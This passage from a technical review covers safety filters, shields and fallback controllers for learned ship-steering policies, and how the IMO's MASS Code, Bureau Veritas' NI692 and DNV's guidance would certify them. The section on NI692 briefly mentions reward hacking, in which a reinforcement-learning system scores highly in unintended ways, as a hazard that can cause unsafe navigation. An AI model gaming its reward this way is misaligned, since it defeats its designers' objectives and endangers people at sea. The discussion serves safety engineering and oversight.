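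Barrier methods can also account for disturbances. *Safe Sliding Mode Control for Marine Vessels Using High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) analyses the conditions under which a vessel stays in its safe set in wind, waves and currents. It also replaces the usual quadratic program with a faster calculation to suit small onboard computers.

The disturbance bounds must cover the worst conditions of the voyage, which makes a filter needlessly cautious on a calm day. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (Mahesh, Paine and colleagues, 2024) instead estimated the disturbance while the vessel was moving. The software compared the vessel's recent motion with its model and attributed the difference to wind, current or faults. It used this estimate ten times a second to calculate where the vessel could go next and whether it could enter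 an unsafe area.

The team tested the system on a small twin-thruster vessel on the Charles River, disturbing it with a sail, a drogue (a device that creates drag in the water) and simulated thruster faults. A controller that adapted to the disturbances had 45% to 81% less position error than the standard one. The safety calculation ran in real time. Its theorem holds only if the estimates of the disturbance are accurate and the disturbance changes no faster than a set limit, which a sudden gust could exceed. The team also assumed that the vessel was heading for a single waypoint, so the calculation did not predict collision-avoidance manoeuvres.

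These river trials are much better evidence about disturbances than most simulations. Paine and colleagues recorded no collisions in 100,000 simulated encounters, but the disturbances moved the vessels at only 0.01 to 0.02 metres per second, at most 2% of their nominal speed. That result is little evidence of how the filter would perform in a strong current.

### Finishing the check on time

Most barrier filters run fast enough for a ship, but some planners do not. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the vessel needed a new command every 100 milliseconds. Their filter took 3.4 milliseconds on average, while a conventional planner took 298. A proof needs an upper limit on the time from sensor measurement to rudder movement, which these averages do not provide.

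Communication between components can cause longer delays than the calculation. Mahesh and colleagues ran their system on two computers with different messaging software and had no guarantee of when a message would arrive. In early tests, delays spread through the system and made the vessel perform poorly. They then ran the software more often and made it tolerate irregular messages, which reduced the problem but did not set an upper limit on the delays.

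Measurements can also have the wrong timestamps. In the Cyprus marina, the sensors' clocks drifted and some data went missing. The researchers corrected the times afterwards by finding moments that appeared in all the recordings, but a ship cannot do this while it is avoiding a collision.

If engineers can put an upper limit on the delay, they can allow for it in the safety distance, as with the interval between checks. The extra distance causes little difficulty in open water. The delay also uses up part of the time that any prediction covers. In the pool tests by Dietrich and colleagues, each check took 0.15 to 0.6 seconds and looked 2.5 seconds ahead, so almost a quarter of that time could pass before the result was ready.

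### Matching the software to the mathematics

A correct theorem does not protect a ship if the software contains a mistake, such as a confusion of units. In the Simplex example, two vessels were closing at 10 metres per second, and the fallback had to take over at 750 metres. If a program read that speed as 10 knots, or about 5 metres per second, it would switch at 701 metres, and the fallback could start 49 metres too late.

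A wrong sign can be just as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues count bearings to port as positive, while navigators measure bearings clockwise, which makes starboard positive. A program that mixed the two conventions could apply the give-way rule to a ship on the wrong side.

Zheng and colleagues warn that information about uncertainty and assumptions can disappear as data passes between components. They recommend that each interface specify its units, coordinate system, expected sensor quality and maximum delay. If a component receives data outside those limits, it should return "unknown". This makes mistakes easier to find, but a safety layer that receives many "unknown" answers will hand control to the fallback more often.

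Formal verification can go further by proving that the code meets its specification. Engineers have to write that specification in exact terms, including any practical additions to the theory, and check the proof again when the software changes. For example, a proof for strict constraints would not apply to the filter of Paine and colleagues, which can loosen its constraints. Even perfect code would depend on the model of the ship and its surroundings. Mahesh and colleagues note that formal methods often rely on assumptions that may not match a system's actual behaviour.

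### When every component is wrong together

A safety layer adds less protection than it seems to if it relies on the same information as the policy. If a ship is missing from the radar picture, the policy may steer towards it, the filter will approve the command, and the fallback will plan as though the water were clear. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once.

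As an invented example, suppose that the policy gives a dangerous command in one encounter out of 100 and the safety layer misses one dangerous command out of 100. If these failures are independent, both occur in one encounter out of 10,000. Now suppose that in one encounter out of 1,000, the other ship is missing from the picture that both components use, and both fail as a result. Together, they now fail in about 11 encounters out of 10,000. A safety layer that was perfect in every other respect would reduce this only to 10.

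Larsen and Mathiassen's results show how such a fault could arise even with two working sensors. Their study did not include a safety filter, but any filter that used the faulty combined list would have missed the same ships as the policy. The ship trials and simulations described earlier mostly leave this problem out. Vaaler and colleagues gave their filter the exact positions of other ships, and Dietrich and colleagues used an accurate motion-capture system in the pool. Their collision rates therefore don't include the risk that the whole system receives wrong information about other ships.

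The remedy is to give the safety layer at least one sensor of its own, with separate tracking software. This is expensive, and the two tracking systems will sometimes produce different results. If the layer intervenes whenever either system detects a ship, it will react to more false alarms. If it intervenes only when both do, one failed sensor can make it miss a real ship.

Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. According to the marina study, cameras become unreliable in rain and heavy rain weakens lidar too, so a camera and a lidar may both miss a boat in a downpour. Radar would then provide a more independent check, if the boat is not in its blind sector. The fallback may also need separate information about the ship's own position and the current, since an error in either could put both the policy's route and the escape route over the same shoal.

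## What does the International Maritime Organization's code require of autonomous navigation?

Under the IMO's voluntary MASS Code, autonomous ships should be as safe as conventional ships are expected to be. The government that registers a ship decides whether its design meets that standard. Several provisions suit a learned policy with a safety layer, especially those on independent protections and on what happens when autonomous navigation fails. The hardest provision for a neural network to meet is that software be explainable in all its decision-making. The Code does not mention machine learning or set a pass-or-fail test for learned policies.

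### Who approves a ship

The IMO writes rules, but the Administration (the government of the ship's flag state) approves ships, often delegating the work to a classification society.

Under the MASS Code, the Administration or an organisation it recognises issues a MASS Safety Certificate in addition to the ship's ordinary certificates. The IMO's model form certifies that the ship's autonomous functions "have been demonstrated to be safe". An attached record lists the conditions in which the ship may operate, its fallback states, the division of tasks between people and machines, and every authorised departure from existing rules. A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

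The certificate lapses if the ship moves to another flag, and the new Administration must satisfy itself that the ship complies. Two Administrations could reach different conclusions about the same learned policy and safety layer because the Code leaves much to their judgement.

### A voluntary code for now

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) in May 2026 and invited governments to put it into effect on 1 July. Its provisions are worded as what a ship "should" do, and no state has to apply them. Autonomous ships are still bound by the COLREGs and by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety.

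The Code covers cargo ships within the scope of SOLAS, which broadly means those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. It applies when the Administration considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The committee also invited governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. Even a fully crewed cargo ship could come under the Code if a learned policy handled its collision avoidance.

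IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) sets 2030 as the target for adopting a mandatory version of the Code, which would enter into force in 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group that drafted the Code agreed that 2032 was ambitious but kept it.

Before then, an experience-building phase is supposed to show how the voluntary Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to design it in May, so the committee left the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a data repository to its next session. IMO's circular letter *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December the committee had not decided on any of them. If the template requires reports of how often safety layers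 intervene and fallback controllers take over, it could provide the data from regular service that researchers on learned navigation lack.

### Five steps to a certificate

The Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap. The party seeking approval, such as the shipowner or builder, is called the submitter. The submitter starts with a Concept of Operations, a document that describes the ship, its tasks and its operating limits. The Code does not specify what each step involves for a learned policy, so the last column of the table gives suggestions.

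| Step | Main content | For a ship with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of Operations and a first risk assessment | State where the policy may steer and what the safety layer does |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks and a test plan | Agree on tests of the policy, the safety layer and the fallback, including tests with faulty inputs |
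| Testing and simulation | Test reports that follow the plan | Run simulated encounters, then sea trials |
| Final approval | Final design documents, with evidence for each requirement | Show that the installed software is the version tested |
| Operation | Regular surveys, and reassessment after changes | Reassess the policy after retraining |

The submitter and the Administration agree on the detailed criteria. The Code gives no maximum collision rate, only the comparison with a conventional ship.

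The code recommends simulation before, but not instead of, trials of the complete ship. Sea trials alone, however, could not establish a low collision rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a ship collides in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 would require about 30,000 encounters without a collision, which would take more than eight years at ten encounters a day. An Administration will therefore have to rely on simulation or proof for rare events and use the trials mainly to check that the model of the ship is accurate.

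A provisional certificate lets a ship begin operating while these trials are still under way. The submitter must first have tested the individual systems, and the Administration must have accepted any simulation results. The Administration then limits the certificate to a particular area and period. The Code also calls for additional protection during the trials, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For a ship designed to sail without a crew, this could mean putting an officer on the bridge. The adopted text gives the Administration the task of issuing provisional certificates, although before the Code was final some delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should do so.

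Approval does not automatically cover later versions of the software. The Code calls for an additional survey after major modifications, which can include updates that affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. The submitter must also re-evaluate the Concept of Operations when software changes. Retraining a policy would probably trigger both requirements. A policy that kept learning at sea would be harder to fit into this scheme because it would change between surveys. The Code states that systems should be able to adapt to changing environments but does not specify whether they may do so by learning in service.

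### Independent protections

Paragraph 7.9 comes closest to describing a safety layer. It calls for designers to guard against both single failures and foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once. They should do this mainly through "independent mitigation layers", including fallback states, with more layers where the risk is greater.

A safety filter looks like an independent layer, but the Code does not define "independent". An Administration might accept a filter that runs on its own computer but shares the policy's radar picture. It would also have good grounds to refuse, because heavy rain and blind sectors are foreseeable and can cause errors in both the filter and the policy.

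The risk assessment should also consider what the Code calls systemic failures, which arise from the structure of the whole system, including unforeseen interactions between its parts. Adding a safety layer can create such interactions. For example, the shield that Krasowski and Althoff added after training often kept the ship from reaching its goal even though nothing had malfunctioned. Testing the policy and the shield separately would not have revealed this problem.

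Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). Some of the domain's limits are easy to monitor, such as wind or the number of ships within six nautical miles, which the Code's annex suggests as a possible traffic limit.

A ship cannot use such limits to detect when its policy is about to fail. The baseline policy of Müller and colleagues broke its give-way duty in most of their adversarial encounters, although these involved only two ships in open water. A monitor that counted ships and measured the wind would have raised no alarm. A safety layer helps because it checks the command itself. But it also has an ODD, such as the range of currents and sensor errors its proof covers, and it must detect when it has left that range.

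Under paragraph 16.3.2, the crew or operators should be able to run the ship safely "by alternative means" if the autonomous navigation system fails. Which means qualify depends on what the designer counts as part of the system. If the system consists of the policy, the filter and the fallback controller, rejecting the policy's command is part of normal operation, and the ship needs something else, such as a remote operator, in case all three fail. If the designer counts only the policy, the fallback controller could itself be the alternative means. The Code defines the system as one that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions, which fits either reading, but the first reading gives the ship more protection.

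Under the same paragraph, the navigation system should coordinate with the ship's other systems so that they do not issue conflicting commands. A designer would have to show that the policy and the fallback can never steer at the same time, even if a message between them arrives late.

### Collision avoidance and human control

Paragraph 16.4.3 calls for a means of complying with the COLREGs. Changes of course or speed should be timely, stay within the ship's safe operating limits and respond to an assessed risk. They should not create another situation that poses an intolerable risk to any ship or to the sea. The Code adds no numerical values to the COLREGs, so designers who formalise "ample time" will have to justify the values they use.

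A filter that acts only at the last moment, like the one for Cybership II, would not satisfy this paragraph by itself. The policy or another component has to give way early, with the filter as the last protection. An emergency stop that cancels out another ship's avoiding turn, as in the earlier crossing example, would conflict with the provision on creating new risks.

The Code requires human oversight even when a ship has a safety layer. Under section 8.7, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate and override it.

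Operators should also be ready to take over at any time "without risk to the outcome of the task", and should have ample time to understand the situation first. Taken literally, this rules out any design in which a person must rescue the ship from a fast-developing encounter. The captains whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed needed about three minutes to be ready. The safety layer could provide that time by keeping the ship safe until the operator is ready. This would fit the Code much better than handing over control at the moment the policy fails.

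Under paragraph 16.5, the means of override should be simple, independent of the systems they control, and able to give a person control immediately. The gradual joystick handover that Christensen and colleagues tested might not count as immediate.

A filter that stays on after an override could change the operator's own commands. An officer may have good reason to pass closer to another vessel than the filter allows, for example to rescue people from it. If the override also switches off the filter, the officer can do this, but nothing checks for the officer's mistakes. The Code does not discuss this choice, though its requirement for independence favours letting the override bypass the filter.

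### Must a neural network explain itself?

Under paragraph 10.4, software should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its operational life and for all decision-making processes. On a strict reading, somebody must be able to explain each decision, which would rule out an opaque network. But the next sentence gives the purpose as helping relevant personnel appropriately understand the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A submitter could provide these for a neural network by documenting its training data, reward function and tests.

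The second reading fits the whole paragraph better, but a cautious Administration could cite the words "all decision-making processes" to insist on the first. The Code provides no test for deciding between them.

A safety layer makes part of the decision explainable. If a filter changes a turn of 5 degrees into one of 20, it can record which ship and which distance limit required the change, but not why the policy proposed 5 degrees. A shield that permits two turns to starboard can show why both are acceptable, but not why the policy chose one of them. An Administration might decide that this is enough, since the shield has already checked the options the policy chooses between. That argument is weaker when the policy has more freedom, for instance before the shield has detected an encounter.

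Under paragraph 10.6, software should perform consistently with its objectives in a variety of circumstances. Non-deterministic software can meet this requirement, because two slightly different turns can both serve the same objective, but freezing the network's weights and turning off sampling would make consistency easier to demonstrate. Under paragraph 10.7, operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time. This is difficult for a steering policy, because an encounter rarely has a single correct command to compare with the policy's output. The safety layer could at least show the operator whether it had accepted, changed or rejected each command.

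The Code's rules on data logging suit learned policies better. Under Section 9.10, ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions. If the policy's weights are frozen and sampling is off, investigators should be able to reproduce each command using the exact software and its recorded inputs from the whole encounter. The log should also include the commands the policy proposed before the filter changed them, because otherwise a dangerous policy with a good filter would look safe.

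None of these provisions mentions artificial intelligence, machine learning or neural networks. The Code describes itself as "technology neutral" and applies the same principles to a learned policy as to a conventional planner. It does not ban learned components, but it does not specify how much training data is enough or how a submitter should show that test encounters represent real traffic. Under the Code, designers should prevent "unintended bias" in software, but it does not define what bias would mean for a ship's steering. For methods, it refers to general standards on software quality and electronic safety systems.

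### The European request for AI standards

The European Union has asked for a more specific standard. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), a draft in the name of all 27 member states and the Commission, proposes that the IMO write performance standards for AI in navigational and communication equipment wherever AI failure could endanger people, property or the sea. The standards would cover risk management, data quality, robustness and cybersecurity, human oversight, and record-keeping.

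The draft argues that the bodies that certify equipment cannot check AI "against an objective standard", so they must either turn applicants away or approve equipment by inconsistent criteria. It also predicts that the IMO's framework for autonomous ships will not provide sufficient procedures for assessing AI in this equipment. The adopted Code largely confirms this prediction, because it lists reliability, robustness, transparency, cybersecurity and human oversight as aims but gives no method for measuring them in a neural network.

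The draft gives less support for its claim about certification. It cites no refused application and no conflicting approvals. Its one example is the classification society DNV, which has introduced its own class notations for autonomous shipping. This shows only that one society has filled the gap with its own criteria. The draft also contrasts machine learning with the "deterministic" logic of traditional software, but this is misleading for a frozen policy that runs without sampling, which is normally deterministic too. The draft is more convincing when it warns that a system can be reliable in familiar conditions and fail in cases that its training data did not represent.

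The proposed standards would work through type approval, in which an authority approves a model of equipment before shipowners install it. Under the MASS Code, approval instead covers the ship as a whole, and individual systems are part of the testing. A shipowner might benefit from both, since the ship's assessors would not have to examine a type-approved tracking system from scratch.

The standards would clearly apply to an AI that classifies objects on the radar, but they may not apply to a learned policy that uses its results to steer the ship. The draft defines the equipment they cover as bridge and radio installations that SOLAS requires, but SOLAS does not require ships to carry an autonomous navigation system. The draft's examples include radar, electronic charts and integrated navigation systems with AI-based decision support.

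The EU's Marine Equipment Directive of 2014 governs equipment on ships that fly the flag of a member state. The AI Act of 2024 sets safety requirements for high-risk AI systems, but according to the European Commission, these apply to marine equipment indirectly. Article 105 of the Act requires the Commission to take them into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards under the Directive. A manufacturer of an AI-based radar would therefore meet them as part of the Directive's equipment standards. The Commission also argues that an IMO standard could alter these two laws, and that the EU therefore has exclusive competence over the proposal and its members must act together.

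The Maritime Safety Committee does not appear to have taken up the request in May. The IMO's report on the session covers seven proposals for new work, and the European one is not among them. The Commission's published version is dated 29 July 2026, two months after the session ended, although its text gives 10 February as the deadline for sending the proposal to the IMO. The draft schedules the work for 2027 and 2028, so a later start would probably push the standards closer to the 2030 target for the mandatory Code.

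## What do classification societies say about approving learned components?

Classification societies will assess learned components, but they mostly tell developers what evidence to supply and set the pass criteria case by case. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is particularly detailed. It covers reinforcement learning and allows a system to keep learning at sea if an expert supervises it. However, it excludes the integration of a learned component into a larger system, which a safety layer depends on. DNV assesses whole systems, using a general process for finding and reducing risks.

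### How strongly each document binds

Under SOLAS, ships must meet the structural, mechanical and electrical requirements of a classification society that the flag state recognises, so a society's rules have nearly the force of law. A society's other documents are much less binding.

| Type | What it is | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A technical requirement for ships in the society's class | Binds every ship it applies to |
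| Class notation | A label on the class certificate for ships that meet a further set of requirements | Binds if the owner chooses it, or if a contract or flag state calls for it |
| Guideline or guidance note | A method that the society considers suitable | Binds if the parties agree to use it |
| Recommended practice | Advice on good engineering, often for several industries | Binds if a contract or regulator calls for it |
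| Approval in principle | A statement that the society sees no major obstacle in an early design | Does not permit a ship to operate |

DNV issues one main edition of its rules a year, after a consultation. The July 2026 edition contains 92 documents and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (DNV, 2026). Its highlights for ships include new notations for batteries and shore power, but nothing on autonomous navigation or AI.

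When DNV launched its notations for autonomous ships, it stated that flag and coastal states are ultimately responsible for approving these ships, so a notation does not replace the flag state's approval.

### A policing function in 2017

Several years before these documents appeared, the British society Lloyd's Register worked on a related problem in MAXCMAS, a £1.27 million project led by Rolls-Royce. The project ran from 2015 to 2017 and developed software to steer ships by the COLREGs. *MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017) explains that the software's collision-avoidance module was non-deterministic, so the same encounter could produce different routes.

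The module's route through safe water varied because of the route planner, not machine learning. The planner used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate routes towards the best ones found so far, with some randomness at each step. The rest of the module was deterministic. Given the same inputs, it always gave the same collision risk, applicable COLREGs rule and area of safe water.

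This was awkward for a society because the usual software standards were designed for deterministic behaviour. The team looked at standards from several industries, including IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and DO-178C for aircraft software. The most promising idea it found came from research on routes for groups of drones. A separate "policing function" would limit what the non-deterministic software could do, and engineers could assure that function under the existing standards.

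A policing function is a kind of safety layer. The argument for safety does not depend on how the planner chooses its route, so a policing function suits a learned policy just as it suited the swarm planner. The two planners have different weaknesses, though. Engineers could make the swarm planner repeatable by fixing its random numbers, and its objectives (low risk and a short, smooth path) were explicit. A learned policy with frozen weights is already repeatable, but it is hard to see why it chooses a route.

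The policing function was still a proposal in 2017, but the team had tested the avoidance module in 36 basic trials on a bridge simulator, each with one other ship. The module responded correctly when the other ship followed the rules, but the team had to change it before it could handle ships that broke them. The pass mark was also lenient, because a single breach of the criteria counted as a system failure only if the module repeated it in later experiments.

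### What Bureau Veritas asks for

Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, published guidance note NI692 in October 2025. The note divides the work between a provider, which develops the learned system, and a deployer, which adapts and operates it. One company may be both. The provider and deployer together submit 18 documents. The last column of the table shows how the requirements apply to a learned steering policy.

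| Subject | Documents | For a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 4 | Where the policy may steer, which functions rely on learning, how people supervise it and who is responsible |
| Risk | 5 | Hazards, protective measures, biases, effects on people and the environment, and the events that trigger a reassessment |
| Data | 2 | Where the training encounters came from and how the developer processed them |
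| Model | 2 | The network, the reward function and the test scores |
| System | 3 | Trials in real conditions, the hardware and software, and the automatic safeguards |
| Service | 2 | Monitoring and maintenance |

For reinforcement learning, the provider should also describe the training environment, justify the reward function and explain how the policy balances trying unfamiliar actions (exploration) against choosing actions already found to work. Research papers such as the one by Müller and colleagues already include much of this information.

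The risk assessment covers every stage from data collection to maintenance. For each risk, the developer lists the hazard, its causes, its consequences and the measures against it, and rates its severity if possible. One of Bureau Veritas' examples is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Bureau Veritas lists "unsafe or inefficient navigation" as a possible result.

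The guidance lists twelve kinds of protective measure, and a developer who leaves one out should document the reason. Most of them, such as alarms, operator training and a means of overriding the system at any time, would suit any automated system. Two apply only to reinforcement learning, safeguards against reward hacking and "circuit breakers". The guidance does not define "circuit breaker". The term could plausibly cover a shield or safety filter, but it could also cover a simple switch that turns the policy off, which would leave the ship in traffic with nothing steering it.

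The list also includes redundancies, such as a backup of the learned system, its model or its input data. Bureau Veritas does not ask for the backup to work differently from the original, although two copies of the same network would give the same dangerous command in the same encounter.

### Who steers after a failure

Bureau Veritas grades automation from A0, where people do everything, to A4, where the system informs the operator only in an emergency. It grades human oversight separately, from taking part in every decision to reviewing events afterwards. A policy that steers by itself while an officer watches and can intervene would be graded A3.

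The guidance illustrates most of its requirements with a navigation system of this kind, which avoids collisions under human supervision. The system operates normally only if visibility exceeds 2 nautical miles. If one sensor fails, it enters a degraded state, switches to a simplified model and slows the ship. If several sensors fail, it enters a fall-back state, in which the crew take manual control and the system stops steering.

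The weak point is the time before the crew are ready. The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues needed about three minutes, in which a ship at 12 knots covers 0.6 nautical miles. The example includes an automatic switch to a backup model if the main one fails, but that may not help if the sensors are at fault, because the backup could receive the same bad data. In a sample test report, the system has to recover within two seconds of a state change, but that limit applies to the software and does not include the officer's preparation.

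The deployer should also install automatic safeguards that respond when data is missing or poor, when test scores during operation fall outside their limits, or when the system leaves its intended conditions. These triggers would catch many faults but could miss a bad command in an ordinary encounter with good data. The safeguards should also respond to "anomalies or unexpected behaviours". A check that each command leaves the ship a safe way out would fit that description, but the guidance does not specifically call for one.

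### Test scores and pass marks

The provider evaluates the model in eight respects: performance, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. For each, it chooses a measure, sets a pass mark and justifies both. Bureau Veritas may reject a pass mark it considers insufficient, and gives a maximum error rate of 30% as a possible example.

Opacity and non-determinism do not automatically disqualify a learned component. A provider can address opacity with tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP might show that another ship's bearing strongly influenced a turn, but this would not establish that the turn was safe. A frozen policy that runs without sampling should easily achieve reproducibility, which means consistent results under the same conditions.

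The sample pass marks are for software that detects vessels in images, and they illustrate the format rather than set requirements. They include 90% accuracy, 85% when someone deliberately disturbs the images, and 80% on images unlike those in training. In the example, the model's lowest scores were 83% on disturbed images and 76% on unfamiliar ones, but it passed because its averages were high enough.

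An average like this would be a poor test of a steering policy. Müller and colleagues' baseline policy would pass a 90% threshold on random scenarios, although it broke its duty in most adversarial ones. A surveyor would have to ask for separate figures for encounters in which a duty arises and for adversarial encounters.

For decision-making models, the guidance suggests measures such as average reward and success rate. Average reward can stay high despite rare collisions. Success rate is more useful if a collision counts as a failure, but the provider still has to choose encounters that are hard enough.

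The deployer then validates the system in real conditions and in each of its operating states, including the fall-back state. Bureau Veritas accepts statistics, simulation, physical trials and formal proof as methods. A developer could therefore submit a mathematical proof about a learned component, although the proofs described earlier mostly cover the safety layer around it.

### Learning and retraining in service

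Bureau Veritas does not prohibit learning after deployment, but it says the deployer should set boundaries on the system's exploration and limit how many novel actions it may try in each episode. It also says a qualified expert should continuously supervise, interpret and document the process.

If the guidance is read literally, this supervision applies to every reinforcement learning agent, including a policy with frozen weights. That would be expensive for a shipowner, who would need the expert for as long as the policy was in use. Elsewhere, the guidance describes decision-making models as designed to update themselves continuously, which suggests that the supervision was meant for agents that are still learning. The limits on exploration would have no effect on a frozen policy, because it does not explore.

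A retrained system needs a new approval when the change affects its operational context, meaning its tasks, limits and operating conditions. Other updates require repeat testing, followed by a maintenance report. Bureau Veritas may also call for a new risk assessment if, for example, the system becomes more complex or performs much worse.

A developer could therefore retrain a policy for the same ship and the same waters without automatically needing a new approval. The new policy might behave very differently from the old one, as the repeated training runs by Pham and colleagues showed. Repeating the tests would reveal some of these differences, but the companies would be checking their own work. The society could address this by requiring its approval for any change of weights.

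### The two exclusions

NI692 covers only machine learning and excludes symbolic AI, which Bureau Veritas defines as systems that reason with fixed logic, such as if-then rules. The shield that Krasowski and Althoff built from the COLREGs closely fits this definition. A surveyor could therefore use NI692 to assess the learned policy but would need other rules to assess the shield.

Integrating learned systems into larger ones is also outside the guidance's scope. This exclusion matters more because a policy and its safety layer can each work as designed and still perform badly together, as they did when Krasowski and Althoff added their shield after training. The validation trials should include a check that the learned system is compatible with the larger system, but the guidance has no method for showing that a safety layer makes up for the policy's errors.

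A developer could try to avoid the exclusion by submitting the policy, filter and fallback controller as one machine learning system and documenting the filter as one of its protective measures. The guidance does not rule this out, but most of its tests would still apply to the model and not to the filter's proof.

### DNV's guideline and notations

DNV separates approval of autonomous ships from its advice on AI. Its class guideline for autonomous ships, CG-0264, dates from 2018. A standards catalogue still lists the September 2021 edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, as current, although Ocean News' *DNV Celebrates Advances in Ship Autonomy* reports that DNV later put a revised edition out for consultation.

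The 2021 edition covers four arrangements. In one, software supports an officer on the bridge. In another, a person ashore keeps the navigational watch. In the other two, a person ashore keeps the engineering watch, with or without help from crew on board. A person is responsible for the watch in all four, so none quite fits a policy that steers the ship with nobody on watch.

The guideline has one approval process for new ways of operating a ship and another for suppliers who want DNV to verify their technology. Both help with designs that existing rules do not cover. DNV uses an IMO circular on alternatives and equivalents as the baseline and, if the flag state agrees, acts as an independent verifier. The developer describes the design, identifies its risks and shows how it has reduced them.

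In January 2025, DNV added a family of class notations called Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS). DNV classifies a ship by function (navigation, engineering, operations or safety), by category (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and by whether control is on board, ashore or both. A learned policy that an officer on the bridge can override would come under navigation, supervised autonomy and control on board.

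These categories depend on what people do, not on how the software reaches its decisions, so a neural network and a conventional planner could qualify for the same notation. The risk assessment and the tests would have to reveal the difference between them.

AROS combines that risk-based process with functional requirements. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* gives two general ones: a ship should be able to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the ship. DNV can also evaluate the safety of pilot tests so that developers can "try and fail in a safe way", as its engineer Are Jørgensen puts it.

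Vogler, Sames and their colleagues at DNV describe two stages of qualification. System qualification verifies an autonomous component, and concept qualification examines the whole ship and how its owner plans to operate it. A supplier can reuse a qualified component in other projects, which would save a lot of work for a radar tracker but less for a safety filter. The filter contains a model of one ship's turning and stopping, so the supplier would have to replace the model and check the filter again for another ship.

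They also list what the industry still lacks, including more detailed numerical measures of performance, standardised tests for different operating conditions and clearer competence standards for remote operators. Without standardised tests, two developers could report success rates from encounters of very different difficulty.

DNV's researchers are working on the testing problem. *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, expresses the COLREGs as formal conditions for judging a ship's behaviour in simulated tests. Krasowski and Althoff used a similar notation to restrict a policy's actions. The method can assess an opaque planner because the examiner needs only the ships' tracks. But the examiner has to choose numbers for terms like "ample time", as the designer of a shield does.

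### DNV's recommended practices on AI

DNV (2023) published nine new or updated recommended practices on AI and related digital technology for industries including shipping, energy and healthcare. Two of these practices are the most relevant to learned navigation.

The first, RP-0665, sets out activities and requirements for assuring machine learning applications. DNV's *AI training course* on the practice covers topics including data management, risk management, levels of complexity and high-risk applications.

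The second is RP-0671, DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). It describes how to develop requirements for a particular system and show that the system meets them throughout its life. It defines an AI-enabled system as any system that "contains or relies on one or more AI components" (quoted in *Trustworthy and responsible AI*). A learned policy with its filter, sensors and fallback controller fits this definition, so RP-0671 covers the combination that NI692 excludes.

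The method is a structured argument that links each claim to evidence and assumptions. For a ship with a safety filter, the main claim might be that the ship keeps a set distance from other vessels within its operational design domain (ODD). Supporting claims would cover the filter's proof, the accuracy of the ship model, sensor errors and the longest time a check can take. If the owner replaced the radar, the supplier would renew the evidence for the claims that depend on it. The argument makes missing assumptions easier to spot, but a surveyor still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

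DNV also expects assurance to continue after approval. In 2023 it argued that a conventional certificate, valid for three to five years, could become invalid "with each collected data point", because AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds. This applies to a policy that learns continuously, but not to a frozen one. A frozen policy's test results may still become less relevant if the ship's surroundings change, for instance when a new ferry route alters the traffic.

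DNV (2026) makes that argument more carefully, citing updated models, shifting data and new operating conditions as reasons for monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. The 2023 practices call for assurance at least as often as the system changes. Learning at sea is therefore possible in principle, but a policy that changed its weights after every voyage would need new evidence each time.

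### Does the protection have to be independent?

DNV's most detailed argument about independent protection is in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report advising Norway's offshore safety regulator on oil and gas installations. The report does not bind ships, but it discusses equipment that ships also use. It describes four ways of managing the risk that software fails, and the last column of the table applies each to a ship.

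| Strategy | On a ship with a learned policy |
|---|---|
| An independent control function takes over | A fallback controller steers |
| An independent safety function shuts the process down | The ship stops, which may be dangerous in traffic |
| Restrictions limit the harm | The ship operates only where there is little traffic |
| Developers build the control function to a very high standard | Engineers have to show that the policy is safe by itself |

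The first strategy suits processes that cannot safely stop, such as the thruster systems that hold a drilling rig in place. A ship in traffic often cannot safely stop either. The fourth strategy is typical of aircraft and railways and is by far the most demanding. Markussen and colleagues note that Norway's maritime suppliers have usually relied on combinations of the first three, on the assumption that the control function will sometimes fail.

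Independent protection helps only if something independent of the AI system detects the danger, because the AI may raise no alarm in a situation that its training did not cover. An override that runs on the same hardware as the AI does not count as independent. By this standard, a safety filter that shares the policy's computer or radar picture would be only partly independent.

The standards that the offshore regulator refers to also limit how much risk reduction can be credited to a human operator. Engineers must assume that a control function not developed to a recognised safety level will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. A barrier that a person has to activate should count as reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most. Even with the most favourable values, that leaves one fault per ship per century that the operator does not catch, or about one a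 year in a fleet of 100 ships. Not every fault would cause a collision, but at this rate a watching officer may not be enough protection.

Markussen and colleagues say that non-deterministic software is harder to qualify because the same test can give different results. They are less concerned about opacity, because an operator trying to notice that something is wrong will usually benefit more from understanding the process than the AI. On a ship, an officer who knows how crossings normally develop may therefore be better protection than one who can interpret a neural network.

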